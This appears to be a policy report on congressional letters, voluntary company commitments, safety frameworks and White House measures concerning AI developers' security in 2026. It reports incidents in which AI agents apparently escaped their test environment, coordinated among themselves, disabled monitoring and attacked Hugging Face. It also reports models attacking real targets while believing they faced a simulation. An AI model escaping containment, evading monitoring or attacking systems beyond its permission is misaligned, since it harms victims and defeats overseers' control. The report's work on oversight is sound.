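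The two questions about Chinese citizens could encourage discrimination. A company that expects a senator to ask how many Chinese citizens can access its weights has a reason to reduce that number, whether or not those employees pose any risk. Cautious managers might also stop promoting people with Chinese names. American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, after critics said it treated scientists of Chinese descent as suspects.

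In their letter, Grassley and Banks cite an April 2025 report saying that China's Ministry of State Security deliberately targets ethnic Chinese people, and that the Chinese government intimidates Chinese people abroad who work on frontier AI. On this view, the danger is that Beijing can threaten an employee's relatives, and even a loyal employee might give in. The senators ask about citizenship rather than ancestry, and they do not ask companies to dismiss anyone. Many technology companies already have to ask about citizenship, because showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can legally count as exporting it to that person's country.

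The reply is a good reason to take coercion seriously, but the number of Chinese citizens is a poor measure of the risk. It includes a researcher with no family left in China, but leaves out an American citizen whose parents live in Shanghai and anyone who would steal for money. The question about forbidden jobs is worse, because it suggests that a responsible company would forbid some.

Companies can protect themselves against coercion of their employees without treating staff differently by nationality. Threatening one employee achieves much less if copying the weights requires two people's approval, or if researchers can run experiments without being able to copy the weights. These controls also work against thieves of any nationality. Excluding Chinese citizens also risks losing staff to competitors abroad, since many of the industry's technical staff are not American.

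### Requests after the Hugging Face break-in

Congress responded to the break-in within two weeks of OpenAI's admission that its agents were responsible. The first request was a letter dated 31 July, in which the leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They wanted to know why OpenAI had failed to notice the attack as it happened, and raised the problem of safeguards that had hindered Hugging Face's investigation. Their letter had no list of questions. The committee announced the request on 3 August, the same day 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI.

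A private briefing suits some of this material, because OpenAI could explain an unrepaired software flaw to members and their staff without telling every hacker about it. But the public learns what a company said in such a briefing only if someone who was there reveals it. Both companies had already briefed the full committee's staff in April on their new models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

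On 5 August, Senator Banks wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, rather than to a company, about how the government should oversee models that developers use internally and have not released (Senator Banks's office, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar of Texas led two groups of House Democrats who asked OpenAI and Anthropic to publicly release the logs of their incidents. In the OpenAI letter, published by Representative Casar's office (2026), the members asked how often the company's models had reached the internet without permission and whether the models had ever disabled monitoring. They asked whether OpenAI had reported the software flaws its models found, and whether anyone had fixed them. They also asked how OpenAI had rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities,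 and whether the safeguards for that rating were in place before the test.

The members sent Anthropic a similar list of questions, also published by Representative Casar's office (2026). Anthropic had blamed operational mistakes, saying its models believed they were attacking a simulation. The published evidence for this seemed to be the models' written reasoning. The members pointed out that Anthropic itself had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether Anthropic had checked the explanation in any other way, such as by examining the models' internal activity or rerunning the episodes with something changed. If the explanation is wrong, fixing the test environment would still leave a model willing to attack real targets.

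### What OpenAI and Anthropic answered

Anthropic replied on the 24 August deadline, and OpenAI replied a week late. Casar published both replies and on 2 September told both companies that they had not answered enough (Representative Casar's office, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Neither company had released its logs.

OpenAI referred Casar to already public material: a conference talk, its own report, technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog, and assessments by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. The independent assessments were the most valuable of these, but in the follow-up letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) complained that the company had given the investigators only six days of supervised access and had not let them see everything the models had produced. They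 could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had first broken through OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May.

According to the published reports, about 1,200 agents had coordinated through a message board that they improvised on OpenAI's systems, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued both times. Casar listed many questions that he said OpenAI had left unanswered, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission, how it had rated them, and whether it had told any government agency about the incident. A footnote mentioned earlier activity in May and June without describing it.

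Anthropic disclosed more about its own conduct in its reply. The company said it began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had run follow-up experiments on what the models believed. In the second follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic said very little about the results. Casar also objected to Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attacks, because nobody outside the company could test that claim without the logs.

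According to Casar, Anthropic failed to fully answer most of the questions. It did not say how often models used inside the company had acted outside their permitted environments over the past year, or which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Casar welcomed Anthropic's promise of an independent review by METR, but asked for a date and for publication of METR's full findings.

Some of Casar's complaints are stronger than others. Complete logs might contain working attack methods, stolen passwords and victims' private data, so a company has good reason to redact them or show them only to trusted investigators. Casar also asked both companies to guarantee that nothing similar would happen again, which no company could honestly do. These reasons don't excuse omitting how many times a model left its permitted environment or when a company gave it a safety rating, since publishing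 those facts would hardly help an attacker.

Casar's unanswered questions included whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones. Later in September, after a much larger search, Anthropic reported a fourth.

Casar gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full. It is unclear whether either sent more. On the day of the first letters, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) also asked the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to schedule hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. The 19 members who signed could not call hearings themselves. Gizmodo's *House Democrats Want Tech CEOs to Testify Under Oath* suggested that the letter could help persuade Johnson or other members to look into the incidents, which might eventually lead to subpoenas.

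### The autumn inquiries

On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to OpenAI about nearly 20,000 posts that researchers had found on an abandoned German website. AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had apparently used the site to communicate for weeks. Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had not noticed or disclosed the activity, and whether it had kept information from METR and Redwood Research (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about the site by June. If so, it had a warning before the main attack on Hugging Face.

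Blumenthal also asked what OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises its board, had known and when, and whether the board or company had rejected any of the committee's advice. These questions concern who was responsible for the failure, which technical reports often leave out. He asked why OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, after acknowledging that it was harder to monitor.

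Hawley's letter of the same date was potentially more serious because he was opening a subcommittee investigation. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called it "reckless" for OpenAI to decide against stronger action once its researchers knew that the agents were out of control. He also accused the company of removing important details from its published report. He requested documents including internal communications and an explanation of the leaders' decisions, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.

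A day later Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI responded to both senators in a statement to the Associated Press, saying it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. This hardly answered Hawley, whose complaints included omissions from that report. No formal reply to Hawley appears to be public, and there is no sign of a subpoena.

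Around 1 October, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI for data on every known attempt by a hostile actor to steal model weights, and for details of their defences, according to a short report in Chinese, CFi.CN's *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026). Khanna argued that national security and the economy had never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a few companies.

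Outsiders do not know how often people try to steal weights, so good data would help. But a simple count could mislead, because a company with good monitoring would detect more attempts and might look less secure than one that had noticed none. Companies would also count differently, since one might include every suspicious login and another only intruders who got close to the weights. To compare their counts, Khanna would need a common definition and some information about how each company looks for attacks. The most detailed answers would be safer with a government agency than in a public letter, where attackers could learn which of their methods had failed.

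### What letters can achieve

The Casar letters are the best evidence that a letter can create a useful public record. Readers can compare Casar's specific questions with the companies' answers and see what each company avoided. The letters also led Anthropic to put in writing how late it had started looking. It is much less clear that they caused the larger disclosures, because Anthropic had announced its first three incidents in July and OpenAI had described the break-in at a security conference on 6 August, before Casar wrote to either company.

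The evidence that letters improved security is weaker still. OpenAI shut down the research model at the centre of the incident and postponed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to its weights, the kind of change Grassley and Banks had asked about. But the incidents themselves gave the companies strong reasons to make these changes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said by 28 July, before any of the congressional letters about the break-in, that the company had paused training.

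Anthropic met Casar's first deadline, while OpenAI missed it by a week without any apparent penalty. An ordinary member also has no way to check an answer against the company's records. Even a false answer may not be illegal, because the federal law against false statements covers inquiries that a committee or subcommittee has authorised, and a letter from individual members may fall outside it.

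The members' own claims need checking too. Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, wrote that outside investigators saw data from only one week, while Casar described a period of more than two weeks. Members write these letters to put pressure on companies, and they may also be promoting a bill. Blumenthal used the letter to OpenAI to argue for mandatory independent audits under the senator's own proposal.

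Letters can also discourage companies from disclosing incidents. Most of the questions after July went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed incidents, while a company that had never searched its records had nothing to explain. Sending the same questions to every frontier developer, as Grassley and Banks did, is fairer and gives a more complete picture. Asking all of them whether they have searched their records, and how thoroughly, would make it harder for a company to avoid scrutiny by not searching.

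Persistence and authority seem to matter more than the number of letters. In April 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese AI models. They asked for information and for employees to attend a briefing, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Both companies gave briefings, as did the delivery company DoorDash. In November the chairs published a 50-page report, which also drew on hearings and classified briefings (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The comparison is imperfect because these companies had less to hide than a developer whose agents had hacked someone. But committee chairs have staff and can call hearings, which makes it harder for a company to end the matter with one incomplete answer.

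OpenAI received overlapping requests from at least five congressional offices in six weeks, and it could refer them all to the same published report. House Democrats have considered creating a single AI committee with subpoena power if they regain control of the House. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries was open to the idea in September. One obstacle is that Democrats on the committees that already oversee parts of AI may not want to give up that role.

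## What have companies promised voluntarily, and have they kept the promises?

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have repeatedly promised governments that they will protect unreleased model weights and watch for insider threats. Many have also written frontier AI frameworks, their own protocols for managing catastrophic risks, which call for tighter security as models become more dangerous. Most companies that promised to publish a framework have done so. It is much harder to tell whether companies have kept their security promises, because the wording is vague and few outsiders can inspect their security. Some companies have also weakened their commitments.

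### Promises to governments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September and Apple signed in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Two of the commitments in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) are about security. In one, companies promise to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, give access only to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". In the other, they promise to reward outsiders who report flaws in their AI systems, through bounties, contests or prizes.

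Each company decides which jobs require access and what counts as appropriately secure. The insider threat programme has to match the protection the company gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company with weak protection for its secrets could keep the promise without protecting its weights well. The July version covered only models more powerful than any the industry had released, which might exclude every model from a company that trailed the leaders. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model. Neither version set a deadline or gave anyone a way to check the security promises. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

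The British and South Korean governments obtained more specific promises from 16 companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk that the company would consider intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it, including with "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if nothing could keep the risk below that level. The companies repeated the White House promise on cybersecurity and insider threats almost word for word.

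Each company still sets its own thresholds. It can withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information, but should then share them with trusted parties, such as its home government, "as appropriate". But the Seoul commitments set a deadline for publishing a safety framework, so anyone can see who complied. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 companies, including all the leading American developers, had published frameworks by December 2025. Six signatories had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had never signed.

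The newest promises are in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Quick alerts could help victims like Hugging Face, but the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. It is also too recent to judge whether the companies are keeping their promises.

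| Promise | Who asked for it | Deadline | Level of security | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | US government | None | "Appropriately secure", as each company sees it | None for security |
| Seoul, 2024 | British and South Korean governments | Framework due by February 2025 | Each company sets its own | Optional; companies must explain any role for outsiders |
| Paris Call, 2026 | French government | None | No common limits on risk | Outside testing "where appropriate" |

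Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on implementing safety frameworks and gives members a restricted place to exchange information about risks, though the public cannot see how much they share.

After the Hugging Face break-in, companies formed another group, the Open Secure AI Alliance. About 40 advocacy organisations objected in Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* that a voluntary alliance cannot compel anyone to join, set uniform standards or hold a company to account. They also argued that the break-in proved existing voluntary commitments insufficient. The break-in did expose a gap in those commitments, since neither the White House text nor the Seoul text has a clause on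 keeping AI agents inside a test environment. That also makes it poor evidence that companies break the specific promises they make.

### What companies had disclosed by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues assessed whether the 16 White House signatories had kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. Three indicators concerned weight security: whether a company had suitable cybersecurity for its weights, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limited access to staff who needed it. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

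The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it because they had published nothing that earned a point. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, while Amazon and Google each earned one. Palantir scores zero in the paper's text but full marks in its tables. If the tables are right, the average is 23% and ten companies scored zero, which is still most of them.

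These scores measure what companies disclosed, and the companies had never promised to publish details of their security. A company would score zero if it had excellent defences but disclosed nothing about them, and would earn points for describing good rules even if its staff ignored them. Small differences in wording also affected the scores. Anthropic had published a policy on controlling access, but it received no point for limiting access because the policy did not specifically mention weights.

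A score of zero is less worrying for some companies than for others. The White House asked every company for the same promises, including some that hardly develop models. Meta was then publishing the weights of its main models, so it had to guard them only until their release. Some secrecy is reasonable, but each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, which suggests that others could have disclosed more.

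Companies have much less reason to keep quiet about rewards for reporting flaws, because a bounty works only if the people who might find flaws know about it. Even so, the average score for this promise was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. A zero here is better evidence of an unkept promise than a zero on weight security. Salesforce said that its bug bounty programme fulfilled the promise, but Wang and colleagues gave it no point because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

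Companies' own progress reports often give too little detail to show whether they have kept their promises. In an update published before the summit in France, OpenAI (2025) said it had made "significant investments in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect its research infrastructure, including unreleased weights. This wording closely follows the White House promise. The claim may well be true, but readers can't tell from it how many people could copy the weights or whether the safeguards had ever caught anyone. A few weeks earlier, Wang and colleagues had not found sufficient public evidence of an insider threat programme at OpenAI.

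Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership might have helped, but members also had the most advanced models, the most public attention and large policy teams. The scores also can't show whether a promise changed anything, since a company might have taken the same precautions without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did to fulfil it and what they changed as a result.

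### Security in the companies' own frameworks

A frontier AI framework is usually a set of conditional promises. The company describes a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, or comes close, the company applies stronger safeguards against misuse and stronger security for the weights. This avoids imposing expensive security on harmless models, but it depends on the company testing properly, setting the threshold in the right place and having the security ready in time.

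Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, compared the 12 published frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion and weighted the criteria by importance. Firm commitments earned more than statements that a company "may consider" something. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard was deliberately demanding, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop these practices. But a company that copied the best existing provision for every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so companies could close much of the gap with methods that are already known.

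Amazon scored highest for security measures, at 74%, because it described its security over nearly three pages and named specific encryption standards. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, and Meta 10%. Naver and xAI scored zero, and xAI said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Anthropic and OpenAI both described the security for less dangerous models in detail but were vague or silent about the most dangerous ones, whose theft would matter most.

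Stelling and colleagues separately scored how clearly each company defined the security it would need at each level of danger. G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, scored 90%. It wrote, for example, that even state-sponsored attackers should be highly unlikely to obtain the weights of certain models. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so this score warrants some caution. Google DeepMind scored 75% for linking dangerous abilities to RAND's security levels, although it describes stronger security as only "recommended" in at least one passage. Meta also scored 75%, partly for limiting access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts. OpenAI scored 10% because it did not say how much security would be sufficient.

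Meta set out its goals well but described almost none of the measures for achieving them. No company showed in advance that its measures would be enough. Amazon scored highest on this, at 50%, because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its controls, while eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Few companies had outsiders check whether their measures were sufficient. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest on this, at 25% each.

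Stelling and colleagues judged documents, so their scores could be too low for a company with strong but unpublished security and too high for one that ignores its own framework. They gave credit for having a process without judging its quality. They found one clear case of a company not following through, when xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report of test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing such results. Their scores also predate several important changes companies made in 2026.

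### How companies change their promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the most detailed public history. The company revised it eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, including five times in 2026. Earlier versions grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the ordinary standard, and ASL-3 added protection for models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safety and security measures.

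The changes to security began earlier, in October 2024, when Anthropic replaced many of the specific controls in ASL-3 with a description of the result they should achieve, so that it could adapt as it learned more. It also dropped a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation because, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), these models had not yet reached potentially harmful abilities. That reasoning fits a policy about catastrophic risks, but distillation can still help a competitor, and by 2026 it had become one of Anthropic's main complaints about Chinese companies.

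On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for or under pressure from a capable state. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision" to a footnote. Later in May 2025, the company applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time.

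Anthropic argued that the dangers ASL-3 addressed did not justify defending against these insiders. The main danger was that many people would get access to a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, one that works for almost any request, than through theft. It also thought that few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. For models that could automate AI research, it worried mainly that the models themselves would sabotage its work, which does not require stealing the weights.

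Anthropic's argument reasonably compares how likely the two routes are, but it is less convincing about how much harm one insider could do, because a single thief could post the weights online and give everyone the unguarded model. RAND includes insiders among the attackers that its SL3 should stop, so Anthropic's standard became less demanding than RAND's in this respect. Anthropic also changed the requirement just before it had to meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether it could have met the old one. Despite the exclusion, Anthropic kept an insider threat programme and required two people to approve some kinds of access.

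Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy specified which safety and security measures each level of ability required and included a commitment to pause development. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry have security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. Anthropic itself plans to have protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for such models. It also says that the security goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap are not hard commitments.

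Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The federal government had done less about AI safety than the company had hoped. One company might be unable to achieve the strongest security alone, and Anthropic cited RAND's judgement on SL5 to support this. Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

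Admitting that a promise is unrealistic is better than pretending to keep it. Developers also face a real collective problem, because a thief can steal a similar model from whichever of them has the weakest security. But a company that relaxes its security because others are careless gives the thief another target, and an unconditional promise matters most when competitors have not made it. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have stronger protections. It judges for itself whether either condition is met, and acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know.

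These conditions help explain the case for common rules. Anthropic thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties oversaw every relevant frontier developer, possibly through national regulation. OpenAI has written that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Companies have an interest in rules that also bind their rivals, but their argument could still be right.

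Other companies have left less detailed records. In 2025 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, like Anthropic's policy, allowed the company to consider competitors' weaker safeguards when judging its own. OpenAI has since added a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which covers security and incident response and, according to OpenAI, focuses on specific regulatory obligations. The Preparedness Framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Legal duties therefore seem to have widened the range of harms that OpenAI formally plans for, although a wider definition doesn't by itself make the weights more secure.

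xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. A month earlier, the company had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. xAI may have had technical reasons for dropping the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear justification, which makes it hard to tell a sensible correction from a retreat. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain such changes publicly. Anthropic's changelog explains them well, even where the company's reasons are open to dispute.

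### Evidence that the promises changed behaviour

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's account of its own policy. Anthropic says it developed more accurate classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons because it needed to meet ASL-3. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that these policies later influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. The spread of frameworks is easy to confirm, although the Seoul deadline probably explains much of it after May 2024. Only Anthropic can know why it built its classifiers. They also guard against misuse by customers rather than the theft of weights.

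Outsiders can also compare Anthropic's plans for weight security with what followed, because in October 2024 it published a non-binding list of the controls it planned for ASL-3. It intended to require several people's approval for access to weights, replace permanent access with temporary permission, and plant fake model weights that would reveal an intruder. Anthropic had two-party authorisation in place by May 2025 but was still reducing permanent access in 2026.

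In February 2026, one of the roadmap's goals was to launch ambitious security research projects. Anthropic announced on 2 April that it had launched them, and replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects. The company met the original goal in less than six weeks, so it may already have been close when it set the goal. Starting a project is also much easier than making the weights harder to steal, so the later goals are a better test.

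Anthropic has also admitted to breaking its own rules. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had completed one set of tests three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The admission suggests that someone was checking compliance and that the policy was more than publicity. But the longer interval also shows how easily a company can relax a voluntary rule after failing to meet it.

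Amazon's record hints that deadlines help. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues could give it only one of three points for weight security. A year later, the framework Amazon had promised at Seoul to publish got the highest score for security measures in another study. The two studies used different methods, and better disclosure may not mean better security. But a promise to publish a specific document seems to have produced more public information than a general promise to invest in cybersecurity.

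None of this evidence shows whether companies acted because of their promises or because they wanted to protect models that are very expensive to develop. A company would take many basic precautions anyway. Promises are more likely to make a difference for expensive measures that mainly protect the public, such as defences against a state that wants to misuse a model rather than sell a competing one. The frameworks have been vaguest about these measures, and Anthropic has moved furthest from firm commitments on them.

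### METR's review of Anthropic

Outside review could show whether a company's claims are true. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which describes its safeguards and assesses the remaining danger. In October 2026 METR, the research organisation that had also examined the Hugging Face break-in, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals that nobody intended.

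METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

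This is a good argument for giving reviewers confidential information. Someone who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, and Anthropic allowed METR to say so. Anthropic's rules for full external reviews encourage this kind of candour. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic may stop them from publishing confidential information but not criticism. A trust that helps oversee the company must approve the reviewer.

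Anthropic nevertheless controls much of the process. A full review is required only if a Risk Report covers models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers normally receive the report after the company's executives have approved it, and they cannot delay a model or require fixes. The public has to rely on METR's description of the unpublished examples.

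METR examined the risk from misaligned models, not whether a thief could copy the weights. Monitoring matters for both risks, since a company that watches its own AI agents poorly might also miss an intruder who uses them, but a security review would also need penetration tests. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy. That review does not cover whether the procedures work.

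## How has the White House pressed companies without a new law?

Congress has given the president no specific power over the security of AI developers, so in 2026 the Trump administration used the powers it already had. It offered companies help against distillation and invited them to submit new models for testing before release. In June it used export controls, which are binding, and Anthropic switched off its two newest models for all users worldwide. The episode led to a better filter against misuse. As far as outsiders can tell, none of these measures sets a standard for guarding model weights or for keeping AI agents inside a test environment.

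| Measure in 2026 | Legal force for developers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum NSTM-4, 23 April | None | Offers information and advice about distillation |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | None | Invites developers to let the government test models before release |
| Export-control letter to Anthropic, 12 June | Binding, with possible criminal penalties | Required a licence before any foreign national could use two models |
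| Advisory, 8 September | None | Accuses six Chinese companies of distillation |

### Help against distillation

Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, wrote NSTM-4, a memorandum on the distillation campaigns run mainly from China. It commits the government to tell companies about the attackers and their tactics, help companies coordinate, and develop best practices with them. It also promises to "explore" ways of holding the foreign companies accountable, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A memorandum like this guides officials but cannot require companies to do anything.

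When one developer closes a copier's accounts, the copier can move to another developer, so sharing information is useful. But competitors that exchange information risk breaking antitrust law, and Just Security cites a Bloomberg report that uncertainty about this had limited what companies shared on distillation. The Law Reform Institute has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that narrow exchanges are legal, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. The agencies could do this without Congress. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy research institute IAPS, argues that the memorandum also needs specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips.

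The September advisory went further and named companies. Three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three others (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The names help developers decide which customers to investigate, and publishing them could be a step towards sanctions. But distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). The main defences are checking customers and watching for suspicious use, but neither the memorandum nor the advisory requires American developers to do either.

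### The voluntary review

President Trump nearly signed a stricter executive order but rejected it on 21 May. The draft would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models, The Next Web reports. Trump was concerned that it might weaken America's lead in AI.

The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review of AI models. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.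 The government helps to choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

An executive order instructs federal agencies. It can impose duties on private companies only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. This order imposes none, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

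The tests measure what a model could do to other people's computers, not how well its developer protects it. In this section, the order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on the government's access to a model. The 2023 White House commitments, by contrast, covered access to weights. Early access also lets more people and systems outside the company reach an unreleased model. The outsiders who got into Claude Mythos Preview in April did so partly through a contractor.

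The order also created a clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, where companies and agencies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. This could help AI developers as well as other companies, since attackers often break in through flawed software. Participation is voluntary, and the White House has not named the participants.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to write the detailed framework for the review, and they met the deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was complete but would not describe it, telling reporters that the government did not have to "broadcast" everything unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others the next day, and that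 the companies agreed to the arrangement.

Three unnamed people said the review would exempt open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). These models are less capable than the best closed ones, so exempting them may do little harm for now. But a check before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

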